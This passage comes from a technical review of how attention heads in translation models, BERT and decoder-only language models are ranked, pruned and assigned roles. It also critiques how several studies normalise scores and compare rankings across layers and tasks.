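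The relevant but unconfident head in the first layer was the rare-word head. All four models had one, including those translating into German and French. In subtitle sentences with at least one word outside the 500 most common, it pointed to the rarest token 66 per cent of the time and to one of the two rarest 83 per cent. In a sentence of 8 tokens, pointing at random would give about 12 and 25 per cent. The WMT heads pointed to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of such sentences.

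### Which roles survive pruning

Voita and colleagues then labelled the heads that remained in the subtitle model after gate training. With 17 of the 48 encoder heads left, every role was still present. As more heads were pruned, roles began to move between heads, and some positional heads also started to follow grammatical relations. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads, particularly positional and syntactic ones, are the last to be pruned. They do not include the rare-word head in this conclusion, despite its high relevance in the first layer.

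The 17-head result is weaker evidence than it appears, because several heads can share a role. If the 17 survivors were picked at random from the 48 heads, a role held by one head would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving, while a role held by five would have a 90 per cent chance. The result is therefore most informative about roles held by only one or two heads. A better test would compare the share of specialised heads among the survivors with the share among the pruned heads.

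The labels also depend on the thresholds. "At least 10 per cent" could mean 10 percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. No head in the table is syntactic for adverbs if it means points, but the best heads qualify in three of the four adverb results if it means a tenth of the baseline. On WMT, verb → subject and adjective → noun beat their baselines by exactly 10 points, so a slightly stricter rule would exclude both.

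Voita and colleagues found the roles by examining heads that already had high relevance. Roles found this way will fit relevant heads better than others, which partly explains the agreement between role and relevance. The pruning result is more independent because the gates were trained without reference to the role labels.

Because roles move between heads, it is harder to say why a particular head survived. If a head learned a syntactic role only after another head's gate closed, that role can't explain why its own gate stayed open earlier. But other heads taking over the role suggests that the model needs it, which is evidence for the importance of the role rather than of the head.

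Ordinary further training doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tracked a language model the size of GPT-2 small as its training data changed from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads performed induction, a copying role described below, before and after the change. The two collections were similar and the second phase was short, so roles might still move between heads after a larger change. But the result suggests that closing heads, not just continued training, caused the drift in the translation model.

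### Do surviving BERT heads have meaningful patterns?

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) asked a similar question about BERT and reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT base five times on each of nine language tasks and pruned by gradient score as long as the model kept at least 90 per cent of its performance. They called the heads and feed-forward blocks that survived all five runs of a task "super-survivors". They compared the attention of the super-survivor heads with that of all 144 heads.

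They used five types of attention pattern from earlier work by Kovaleva and colleagues:

- Diagonal: attention to the previous or next token.
- Vertical: attention to punctuation and special tokens.
- Vertical and diagonal together.
- Block: roughly even attention across a sentence.
- Heterogeneous: everything else.

They reasoned that only a heterogeneous pattern could reflect a non-trivial grammatical or semantic relation. A heterogeneous pattern may also mean nothing, so the share of heads with such a pattern is an upper limit on the share that encode such a relation.

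A small image classifier sorted 100 attention maps per task into these types. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 on hand-labelled maps. A second version of the maps multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head moves from that token, which corrects for tokens that get a lot of attention but contribute little to the output. The classifier scored 0.74 on these maps.

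The correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous pattern was almost zero, at 0.015 with ordinary attention weights and 0.025 with the corrected ones. Classification errors would weaken a real correlation, but a classifier this accurate would be unlikely to hide a strong one. With ordinary weights, super-survivors had more block and vertical patterns than BERT's heads as a whole. With corrected weights, diagonal patterns became more common.

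In both studies, the surviving heads included some that attend to neighbouring words, but the researchers disagree about whether this is a meaningful role. Prasanna and colleagues found that many important heads in BERT had diagonal patterns, which they describe as seemingly redundant. Voita and colleagues would call many of the same heads positional and count them as specialised.

Syntactic heads survived in the translation model, but the "heterogeneous" BERT heads, which might have been syntactic, were no more likely to survive than others. That category is broad, so a few syntactic heads could survive reliably without affecting the correlation if most heads in it do something else. The tasks also differ, since choosing a Russian verb ending requires knowing the subject, while judging whether a film review is positive often doesn't. The BERT result is good evidence against assuming that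 a surviving head must encode grammar, but it doesn't show that syntactic heads are dispensable in translation.

### Previous-token and induction heads in decoder-only models

In a decoder-only model, the causal mask hides the next token, so positional heads mainly attend to earlier tokens. Previous-token heads are common in these models and help with a kind of copying called induction.

Suppose a text begins "Mira Okafor arrived late" and later mentions "Mira" again. A previous-token head has already recorded in the vector for "Okafor" that "Mira" came just before it. At the second "Mira", an induction head uses this information to attend to "Okafor" and copies it to the output as the likely next token.

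To find induction heads, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens, repeated once. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A perfect induction head scores 1.

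Xu instead labels heads by selectivity, which is a head's attention to the target token divided by a baseline for other tokens. An induction head needs a ratio of at least 50, and a previous-token head needs at least 100. The paper's formula can't give a ratio above 255 for its 256-token sequences, yet the paper reports a ratio of almost 100 million for one head. The baseline actually used was probably the head's actual average attention to the other tokens. In that case, a head could pass the induction threshold with only about 16 per cent of its attention on the target, and the previous-token threshold with about 28 per cent. Both are much looser than the translation study's 90 per cent rule.

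A head's label can also depend on the position tested. In the model the size of GPT-2 small, seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions Xu checked.

Xu then switched off each group of heads in three models with about one billion active parameters and tested induction on random tokens. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct, in per cent:

| Model | All heads on | Induction heads off | Previous-token heads off | Random heads off |
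|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The induction groups had three or four heads, and the previous-token groups had eight or nine. Removing either group almost completely stopped induction, as the two-step account predicts.

The controls are less convincing. Accuracy was already low, and in OLMoE, removing random heads also caused most of the drop. Xu gives the same random-removal figures for both groups, although the groups differ in size and layers, so the previous-token test may have lacked a properly matched control. When Xu removed several random sets of heads from Pythia 1B, matched to a larger induction group, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent, so some random removals apparently made the model far better at the test.

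Other results from the paper are easier to trust. The smaller model started at 16.1 per cent. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered that by 5 to 10 points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. If the larger models are a guide, the previous-token heads are redundant, meaning the model can do without any one of them but not the whole group. In OLMoE, removing the induction heads also reduced prediction accuracy on ordinary web text, 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

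*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found much more variation between models. Removing the five strongest induction heads cut the models' gain from seeing a random block of tokens repeated by between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, and GPT-2 medium lost only 4.7 per cent. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a model can stop ranking the right token first while still giving it a higher probability than it did on the block's first appearance. But a head can perform induction without being necessary for it, as other heads may do the same work.

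Which role looks most important also depends on the measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with a few examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads had the larger effect on how much the models' loss improved as they received more text, reducing that improvement more.

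Induction can run in both directions if the model has access to the text on both sides of a gap. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied small masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text before and after them. In a representative run, one first-layer head attended to the previous token and another to the next, and removing either reduced induction far more than removing any other head in the layer. These two heads resemble the pair of positional heads in the translation encoder, which also had access to text on both sides.

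Retrieval heads copy relevant information from earlier in a long text, and they also seem to matter for reasoning. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues in which masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads cut performance on step-by-step reasoning tasks by up to half.

### The missing rare-word head

There is much less evidence for a rare-word head in decoder-only models. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for heads that handle rare tokens differently in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens correlated at 0.89, and attention was about equally concentrated for both. Switching off a head selected for its influence changed the neurons most important for rare tokens about as much as switching off a random head.

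This is compatible with the translation result, because Liu and colleagues examined only the last two attention layers, while the rare-word head was in the first layer of an encoder. They also tested whether rare tokens have their own route through the model, not whether any head attends to the rarest word in the context. Their results make a special late-layer route unlikely but leave open whether early layers contain a rare-word head.

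### Heads that move names

Name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output in GPT-2 small's name task, also appear in newer models. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained Hard Concrete gates on Llama 3.2 1B for this task. A closed gate replaced a head's output with its output on a similar prompt that had a different answer. Only 58 of the model's 512 heads survived.

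Haider and colleagues labelled the surviving heads by measuring which name each head attends to from the token just before the answer, and whether its output directly raises the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's. Heads that attend to the correct name and raise its relative logit are name movers. The paper's clearest examples are in the last two layers. A few other heads attend to the correct name but lower its relative logit, possibly to prevent overconfidence. GPT-2 small has both kinds of head.

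The labels for heads that attend to the repeated name are less reliable. The paper calls a head an inhibitor of that name if its score is negative. But the score is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, so suppressing the repeated name should make the score positive. The labels "inhibitor" and "promoter" therefore appear to be swapped. The paper also lists two heads as attending to the repeated name in one analysis and to the correct name in another. The evidence for name movers in Llama is therefore stronger than the evidence that all the roles match GPT-2's.

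Even when a head has the expected attention pattern, the task may not depend on it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this by removing heads with particular patterns from the same three one-billion-parameter models. The table shows the change in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
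| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attention to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers slightly improved accuracy, while removing previous-token heads reduced it to nearly zero. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads improved accuracy, and removing apparent name movers lowered it by 18 points. Removing random heads from the same layers as OLMoE's apparent name movers lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, so the 18-point loss is unlikely to be chance.

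The Pythia name movers evidently do contribute in some way, but their effect shows only when other heads are removed too. Removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name caused a 53-point drop, 20 points more than removing the second group alone. An attention pattern is a useful reason to test a head, but heads with the same pattern can be essential in one model and dispensable in another.

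### Heads that attend mostly to the first token

The most common pattern in many language models is attention to the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. This was the strongest pattern in 54 per cent of Pythia 1B's heads and 78 per cent of OLMo 1B's, by Xu's measure. These heads are called sink heads because they seem to send unused attention to a place where it has little effect.

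*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two explanations for this behaviour. The first token may work as a null position for heads with nothing relevant to attend to, or the model may store information there and retrieve it later. Removing sink heads should be fairly harmless under the first explanation, but some of them may be essential under the second.

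The null-position account has a plausible mechanism. A head's output is small when most of its attention weight falls on a token with a very short value vector. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that sink tokens have much shorter value vectors than other tokens in models that handle several kinds of input, such as audio and video. A head could therefore produce almost no output by attending mostly to the first token.

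Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested whether such heads can be removed. They gave each head a sink score, the average attention weight on the first token, and removed heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B one at a time. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The heads whose removal did harm mostly had low scores. The paper partly defines a sink head as one whose removal has almost no effect, which makes the claim that sink heads are redundant somewhat circular. Its pruning experiments avoid this problem because they rank heads by sink score alone.

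At a pruning ratio of 12.5 per cent, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8 to 64.1 per cent in Gemma 3 4B and from 64.9 to 64.3 in Qwen3 4B. Pruning by the size of weights or activations did worse. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, accuracy fell from 39.2 to 26.3 per cent in Gemma and from 86.1 to 31.7 in Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B lost less, about 5 points each.

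Sok and colleagues recorded attention on MMLU questions at the first step of the answer, which may explain this difference. A head that is idle at that step could still be needed halfway through a written solution, which its sink score would not measure. A high score is better evidence that a head was inactive on the text used for scoring than that the model can do without it.

Two further results support this reading. In the study of multimodal models, removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similar scores clearly reduced it. In Pythia 410M, Xu found a head that attended most strongly to the first token but also performed induction. Removing it halved the model's accuracy on induction.

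## Comparing heads across layers

Studies often report that the most important heads are concentrated in a model's early, middle or late layers. This pattern can depend on how researchers process the scores before ranking them. Some studies rescale the scores within each layer, which removes most of the difference between layers.

### What normalising within a layer removes

The usual method divides each score by the L2 norm of the scores in its layer, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

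$$\hat I_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in \text{layer}} I_j^2}}.$$

Suppose an early layer has two heads with scores of 3 and 4, and a late layer has two with scores of 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing each layer's scores by their norm, which is 5 for the early layer and 0.5 for the late one, gives 0.6 and 0.8 in both layers. Normalisation therefore removes the tenfold difference between the layers.

The normalized scores still show how evenly each layer spreads its importance across heads. If a layer's 12 heads have equal scores, each gets 0.29, whether the original scores were large or tiny. If one head has almost all of a layer's importance, it gets nearly 1 and the other 11 get nearly 0. Removing every head below 0.2 would then keep all 12 heads in the even layer and only one in the uneven layer, even if the uneven layer matters far more to the model.

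Normalising still helps to stop pruning from emptying a layer, because it leaves every layer with at least one head that has a fairly high score. It might also correct for errors that vary with depth, since the gradient score may be less accurate for early heads, whose output passes through more non-linear layers. But gradient scores from all layers estimate the same quantity, so it makes sense to compare them directly, and the raw scores are a better starting point for finding out which layers matter.

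### Translation models

Michel and colleagues used L2 normalisation for their gradient scores, following a recommendation by Molchanov and colleagues. Their clearest evidence about depth doesn't depend on it, because it comes from changes in BLEU. In one attention block at a time, they switched off every head except the one that worked best alone. They left the other blocks intact and retrained nothing. The table shows how BLEU changed from the full model's 36.05:

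| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Encoder-decoder attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

In 15 of the 18 blocks, one head did about as well as 16, with any loss under 0.4 BLEU. The main exception was the last encoder-decoder block, where removing 15 heads lowered BLEU by 13.56, about ten times as much as the same change in the first encoder layer.

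The small losses are somewhat understated, because Michel and colleagues picked the best of 16 heads using the same sentences they scored it on. When they picked the head on one test set and scored it on another, half of the blocks showed a significant change. BERT was less affected. Reducing any one of its layers to a single head changed MNLI accuracy by between −0.96 and +0.10 points, and none of these changes was significant. In both models, reducing every layer at once would require retraining or cause a large loss in performance.

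Michel and colleagues also pruned each kind of attention separately, in order of gradient score. With only 20 per cent of the heads left in either kind of self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU. Removing more than 60 per cent of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations. Normalisation may have made this worse, because it gives the heads of the last encoder-decoder layer no more protection than those of earlier layers, although the table shows that the last layer depends far more on its heads.

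The gates of Voita and colleagues involve no normalisation, since every open head incurs the same penalty wherever it is in the model. As they increased the penalty, encoder self-attention lost heads first. Of the 75 heads left in one model trained on WMT, 14 were in encoder self-attention, 31 in decoder self-attention and 30 in encoder-decoder attention. In a model trained on subtitles, with 61 heads left, the numbers were 13, 17 and 31. Decoder self-attention therefore seems to matter more on WMT than on subtitles, perhaps because WMT sentences are longer.

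In the decoder, self-attention heads survived more often in the lower layers and encoder-decoder heads in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mostly model the target language and the higher layers mostly bring in information from the source sentence. The encoder-decoder results fit those of Michel and colleagues, whose two most sensitive encoder-decoder blocks were the last two. The decoder self-attention results give less basis for comparison, because any one of the six blocks in Michel and colleagues' model could work with a single head.

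### Opposite patterns in BERT

Prasanna and colleagues found that the heads that survived pruning in BERT were mostly in the early and middle layers. They removed feed-forward blocks along with heads, but the pattern was similar when they pruned heads alone. Choi and colleagues, whose combined score HIES adds attention entropy to the gradient score, found nearly the opposite with the gradient score alone. On the grammar task CoLA, with 30 to 50 per cent of heads removed, pruning by this score removed heads mainly from the lower layers, moving roughly upwards. They report similar patterns on other tasks.

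Choi and colleagues argue that this happens because the gradient score comes from one backward pass and so favours heads with a large immediate effect on the loss. But Prasanna and colleagues also computed their scores from a backward pass, so using a backward pass can't explain why the two studies disagree.

Normalisation could. Prasanna and colleagues divided the scores by the L2 norm of each layer. Choi and colleagues rescaled them using the smallest and largest scores, with no separate step for each layer in their formula. Rescaling all heads together in this way leaves their order unchanged. An example with two layers of four heads shows how much the choice can matter:

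| Layer | Raw scores | Scores after L2 normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Late | 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |

Removing the three lowest-scoring heads takes all three from the early layer when the scores are raw, but from the late layer when they are normalised.

This would account for the BERT results only if raw scores were both lower and more even in the early layers. The bottom-up pruning order suggests that they are lower, but whether they are more even still needs checking. The studies also differ in other ways. Prasanna and colleagues recomputed the scores as they pruned and stopped when the model fell below 90 per cent of its original performance. Pruning one fine-tuned model with and without normalisation would show how much of the disagreement comes from that step.

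The same comparison would help judge HIES, which removes heads from lower, middle and upper layers. Normalising the gradient score would probably spread the removals across layers too. Some of the benefit that Choi and colleagues attribute to entropy may therefore come from leaving more heads in the lower layers.

### Removing late attention from decoder-only models

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, compared depths directly by removing attention from 8 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the layers in four ways and measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score about 37.5 per cent. No head scores were involved, so normalisation doesn't arise. The layer numbers start from 0:

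| Layers without attention | How they were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.6% |
| 24–31 | Last eight | 60.4% |
| 23–30 | Similarity of input and output | 58.6% |
| 12–15, 19, 22, 24, 26 | Second derivatives of the loss | 39.8% |
| 0–7 | First eight | 32.7% |

Removing attention from the last eight layers lowered the model's score by about 5 points, while removing it from the first eight left the model no better than guessing.

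"Removing attention" has a special meaning here. Liu and Liu deleted the queries and keys but kept the value and output matrices. Each position then receives only its own value, as if every head put all its weight on the current token:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \alpha\, W_O W_V x.$$

The number $\alpha$ works like a mask variable shared by all the heads in the layer. In the table it is 1. Liu and Liu then searched for the value between 0 and 1 that gave the lowest perplexity, one layer at a time, starting with the last layer and moving down. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best values, in that order, were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. Without queries and keys, the last layer worked best with most of its remaining attention kept, while the other seven worked best with theirs almost or completely off.

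With these values, accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks rose to 64.0 per cent, close to the original. The average score on five tasks with written answers rose from 3.4 to 31.1 per cent, still below the intact model's 43.1 per cent. Late attention therefore mattered little for choosing an answer but a fair amount for writing one. Liu and Liu suggest that errors accumulate over longer answers.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed whole attention blocks from five models, one at a time, up to a total of 16. They started with the blocks that changed their input least, using the score

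$$1 - \cos(\text{input}, \text{output}).$$

This score is not normalised by layer, but it has a built-in depth effect. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a residual stream of length 1, the score is 0.29. If the stream has length 10, the same addition scores 0.005. In models that normalise before each block, a block's additions tend to get smaller relative to the stream as depth increases, so late blocks tend to get low scores.

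Early blocks scored higher than later ones in Mistral and Llama. In the two Qwen3 models only the first block stood out, although later blocks were still more likely to be removed. With eight blocks removed, accuracy fell by less than 6 points in 36 of the 40 model-dataset combinations, and all four larger drops were in Qwen3. With 16 removed, some drops were severe, including 25 points for Llama 3 8B on simple science questions and 39 for Qwen3 4B on film reviews. Low-scoring blocks were always removed first, so the experiment shows that removing them does little harm to accuracy, but it doesn't test whether removing the others would do a lot.

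Sok and colleagues tested both directions, but they removed whole layers, including the feed-forward networks. They always kept the first and last layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score about 34:

| Model | Share removed | Intact | Earliest first | Latest first | Highest sink score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8 | 33.4 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
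| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6 | 34.0 | 46.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9 | 40.0 | 54.1 | 57.0 |

Removing late layers did less damage than removing early ones in all four models. Removing late layers still did a lot of damage, much more than removing attention alone did in the other two studies.

Removing attention isn't the better choice for every size of cut, because only some of the late attention blocks can be removed with little harm. In Gemma 3 4B, a 12.5 per cent cut means removing either 4 whole layers or the attention blocks of 23 of the 34 layers. Sok and colleagues ranked the layers in the same way for both options and found that removing the attention blocks did far more harm.

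### Single heads and whole attention blocks

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead masked heads one at a time and measured the rise in loss on 384 to 768 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. To limit the influence of a few extreme questions, they split the set into three or five parts and took the median result. They then rescaled the scores across the whole model, which preserved the differences between layers.

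Sheth and colleagues found that the critical heads in Mistral 7B Instruct were concentrated in layers 0 to 5, and importance was fairly even in the deeper layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the critical heads were in layers 11 to 14, with others in layers 0 to 2 and 30 to 31, and heads in layers 15 to 27 mostly scored near zero. Fewer than a fifth of the heads in either model had high scores. These patterns are based on the absolute change in loss, so removing a few of the "critical" heads could lower the loss.

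The Llama results agree in part with those of Liu and Liu. When Liu and Liu chose layers by second derivatives, they removed attention from layers 12 to 14, which are inside the critical band, and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The results for the last two layers are harder to reconcile, since Liu and Liu could remove attention from all of the last eight layers with little effect on performance. The two studies used different versions of Llama, but the way they removed attention may also matter. Liu and Liu kept the value and output matrices, whereas masking also removes what a head does with the current token's own vector. The last layer's $\alpha$ of 0.8 suggests that this contribution is useful there.

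Sok and colleagues switched off one head at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing a head in the late layers had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy on average, though a layer average can hide one or two important heads. Removing early heads had little effect in Gemma and Qwen, but removing some early heads in Llama lowered accuracy. In OPT-66B, the important heads cluster in intermediate layers.

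The results for Gemma show why it is unsafe to infer a layer's importance from the scores of its individual heads. Removing single early heads from Gemma 3 4B did little harm, yet removing four early layers reduced its performance to chance. Part of that drop must come from removing the feed-forward networks, but redundancy among heads would produce the same contrast. If heads $a$ and $b$ of the toy model are in an early layer and $c$ is in a late one, masking single heads gives scores of 0 and 0 in the early layer and 1 in the late layer, so the early layer looks useless. But switching off all the heads in either layer raises the loss by 1.

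The inference can also fail in the other direction. If the outputs of two heads largely cancel, removing both does little harm, but removing only one leaves the other's output uncancelled. An attention block could therefore contain heads with high masking scores even if removing the whole block does little harm.

### Why late attention is often cheap

Liu and Liu offer a mathematical explanation based on how similar the vectors of different tokens are within a layer, measured as the average cosine over all pairs of tokens. They prove that as this average approaches 1, the dot products of queries and keys become nearly equal and the attention weights nearly uniform. A head then averages all the values and can't pick out any particular token.

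If this happened in late layers, attention there should be spread widely. But Sok and colleagues found that sink heads, which concentrate their attention on the first token, were especially common in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Liu and Liu pruned. The proof also describes a limit, and large query and key matrices can turn small differences between vectors into large differences in attention.

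The cosine score from earlier pruning studies, which Liu and Liu cite in support, does not test the explanation either. That score compares a token's vector before and after a layer, whereas the proof is about different tokens in the same layer. The tokens' vectors could all remain distinct from one another while each changes very little from one layer to the next.

Sok and colleagues prefer sink heads themselves as the explanation. They suggest that late in the model, once the vectors have settled, many heads have nothing left to add and send their attention to the first token. In three of the four models in the table above, removing the layers with the highest average sink scores did better than removing the latest layers, so sink scores contain information that depth alone doesn't. In the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, removing the latest layers did slightly better, but both methods left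 the model performing so close to chance that the comparison is not very informative.

The explanation works less well for early layers. In Gemma and Qwen, early heads had low sink scores, yet removing them did little harm. In Llama, early layers with raised sink scores included heads whose removal lowered accuracy. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have no theory of why sink heads are concentrated in deep layers. A head might attend to the first token because it has little to contribute, in which case the sink would result from redundancy rather than cause it.

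A simpler possibility is that updates shrink relative to the residual stream. If a late block changes the stream by only a small fraction, deleting it leaves the next layer's input nearly intact. But small changes can matter when they point in the right direction. The clearest name movers in Llama 3.2 1B, described in the previous section, are in its last two layers. Tropeano and colleagues also found that removing more blocks worsened calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) in Mistral and Llama, sometimes while accuracy stayed about the same.

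Early blocks also have more layers after them. Removing one changes the input to every later layer, and in a frozen model those layers can't adjust. Removing early attention would therefore hurt performance more, even if early attention did no more than late attention. If this explains the difference between early and late layers, retraining should remove much of it, because the later layers could then adapt.

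### Whether location matters after retraining

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, argue that a head's location is a poor guide to whether it can be pruned. They removed randomly chosen heads from translation models and BERT, then continued training. In English-to-Russian and English-to-German models with 144 heads, removing 60 per cent at random lowered BLEU by at most 0.15. Even with one head left in each attention block, BLEU fell by only 1.62 and 1.03 respectively.

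To test location, they used the pattern that Voita and colleagues had found. One set of models kept more heads in the supposedly important places, which are the lower layers for self-attention and the higher layers for encoder-decoder attention. Another set did the reverse. With half the heads removed, for example, the important layers kept six heads each in the first set and two each in the second. These are the BLEU scores for English to Russian, where the unpruned model scored 29.09:

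| Heads removed | More heads kept in important layers | Fewer heads kept in important layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Keeping the important locations was better in three cases and worse in two, and no difference exceeded 0.4. Learned gates can produce a clear map of locations even if other locations are almost as good, because a small advantage is enough to decide which gates stay open. The map shows which heads survived, but not how much the model would lose with others in their place.

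The type of attention made little consistent difference either, at least until few heads were left. With 82 per cent of heads removed, the model with only 5 encoder-decoder heads scored worst, at 26.95. The models with the fewest heads in encoder or decoder self-attention scored 27.24 and 27.83. Still, the model lost 90 per cent of its encoder-decoder heads, along with many others, and dropped by about 2 BLEU, whereas Michel and colleagues found that translation collapsed after they removed more than 60 per cent of encoder-decoder heads.

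Budhraja and colleagues retrained their pruned models before measuring them, with 30 passes through the data for translation and 10 for BERT. That was long enough for the remaining heads to compensate for the missing ones. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the loss of 13.56 BLEU from the last encoder-decoder layer, which was measured without retraining. A head's location matters less to an engineer who plans to retrain, but it can matter a great deal to someone explaining the original model or pruning a large one without retraining.

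BERT behaved as this reply would predict. Budhraja and colleagues removed all attention from half of its 12 layers and fine-tuned the rest. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy was as follows:

| Layers without attention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9% |
| Odd-numbered layers | 88.7% |
| First three and last three | 88.3% |
| Even-numbered layers | 87.3% |
| Last six | 87.2% |
| First six | 87.0% |
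| Middle six | 86.4% |

The first eight layers of the frozen Llama model were harder to replace than the last eight, but in the fine-tuned model the first six layers were no harder to replace than the last six. The models also differ in design, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the difference.

Budhraja and colleagues do find one effect of location. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing attention from the middle layers hurt performance more than removing it from the same number of layers split between the two ends. But the middle six layers form one unbroken run, while the first three and last three form two shorter ones. Removing attention from the middle six was only 0.6 to 0.9 points worse than removing it from other unbroken runs. Removing it from the odd layers and from the even layers gave results 1.5 points apart, even though both choices affect every other layer, so a gap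 of 0.6 to 0.9 points is weak evidence that the middle layers are special.

Retraining doesn't make every choice of heads equally good. Voita and colleagues used a similar English-to-Russian model and the same amount of WMT data, which allows a rough comparison between learned gates and random removal. The table shows the change in BLEU from each study's own unpruned model:

| Heads removed | Learned gates | Random removal |
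|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| 81–82% | −0.70 | −1.12 |

Random removal did as well as the learned gates at 60 per cent, and the gates did better only when fewer heads were left. Choosing heads carefully seems to become worthwhile at about the point where the remaining heads can no longer compensate for a bad choice.

Budhraja and colleagues also looked for heads that did most of the compensating. In BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the query, key and value matrices of the remaining heads changed by similar amounts, and the average change in any two layers differed by less than 10 per cent. They conclude that compensation is spread roughly evenly. That may be true, but the size of a weight change doesn't show how much of the lost performance it restored. A small change in one head could restore more than a large one in another. Masking the remaining heads one by one,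 before and after fine-tuning, would be a more direct test.

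## Testing whether a ranking holds for other tasks

A head's importance score depends on the texts used to measure it. If rankings change from task to task, an engineer who prunes a model using one dataset may remove heads that matter for another task. A researcher who calls a head important would have to name the task.

### Three ways to compare rankings

Rank correlation uses the position of every head. If $d_h$ is the difference between a head's positions in two rankings of $N$ heads, with no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

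$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It counts a move from 1st to 101st place as much as a move from 4,001st to 4,101st. Most heads have scores close to zero, so their order may be largely noise, which can keep the coefficient low even if two tasks depend on the same few heads. With 4,608 heads, a correlation of only 0.04 is significant at the 0.01 level, so statistical significance doesn't show that two rankings are similar.

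Top-set overlap compares only the highest-scoring heads. Two random top-30% sets share 30 per cent of their heads on average, so an overlap of 30 per cent is no evidence of agreement. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index $J$, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For sets of equal size, the overlap is $2J/(1+J)$. A Jaccard index of 11 per cent therefore means an overlap of about 20 per cent, which is the average for two random top-20% sets.

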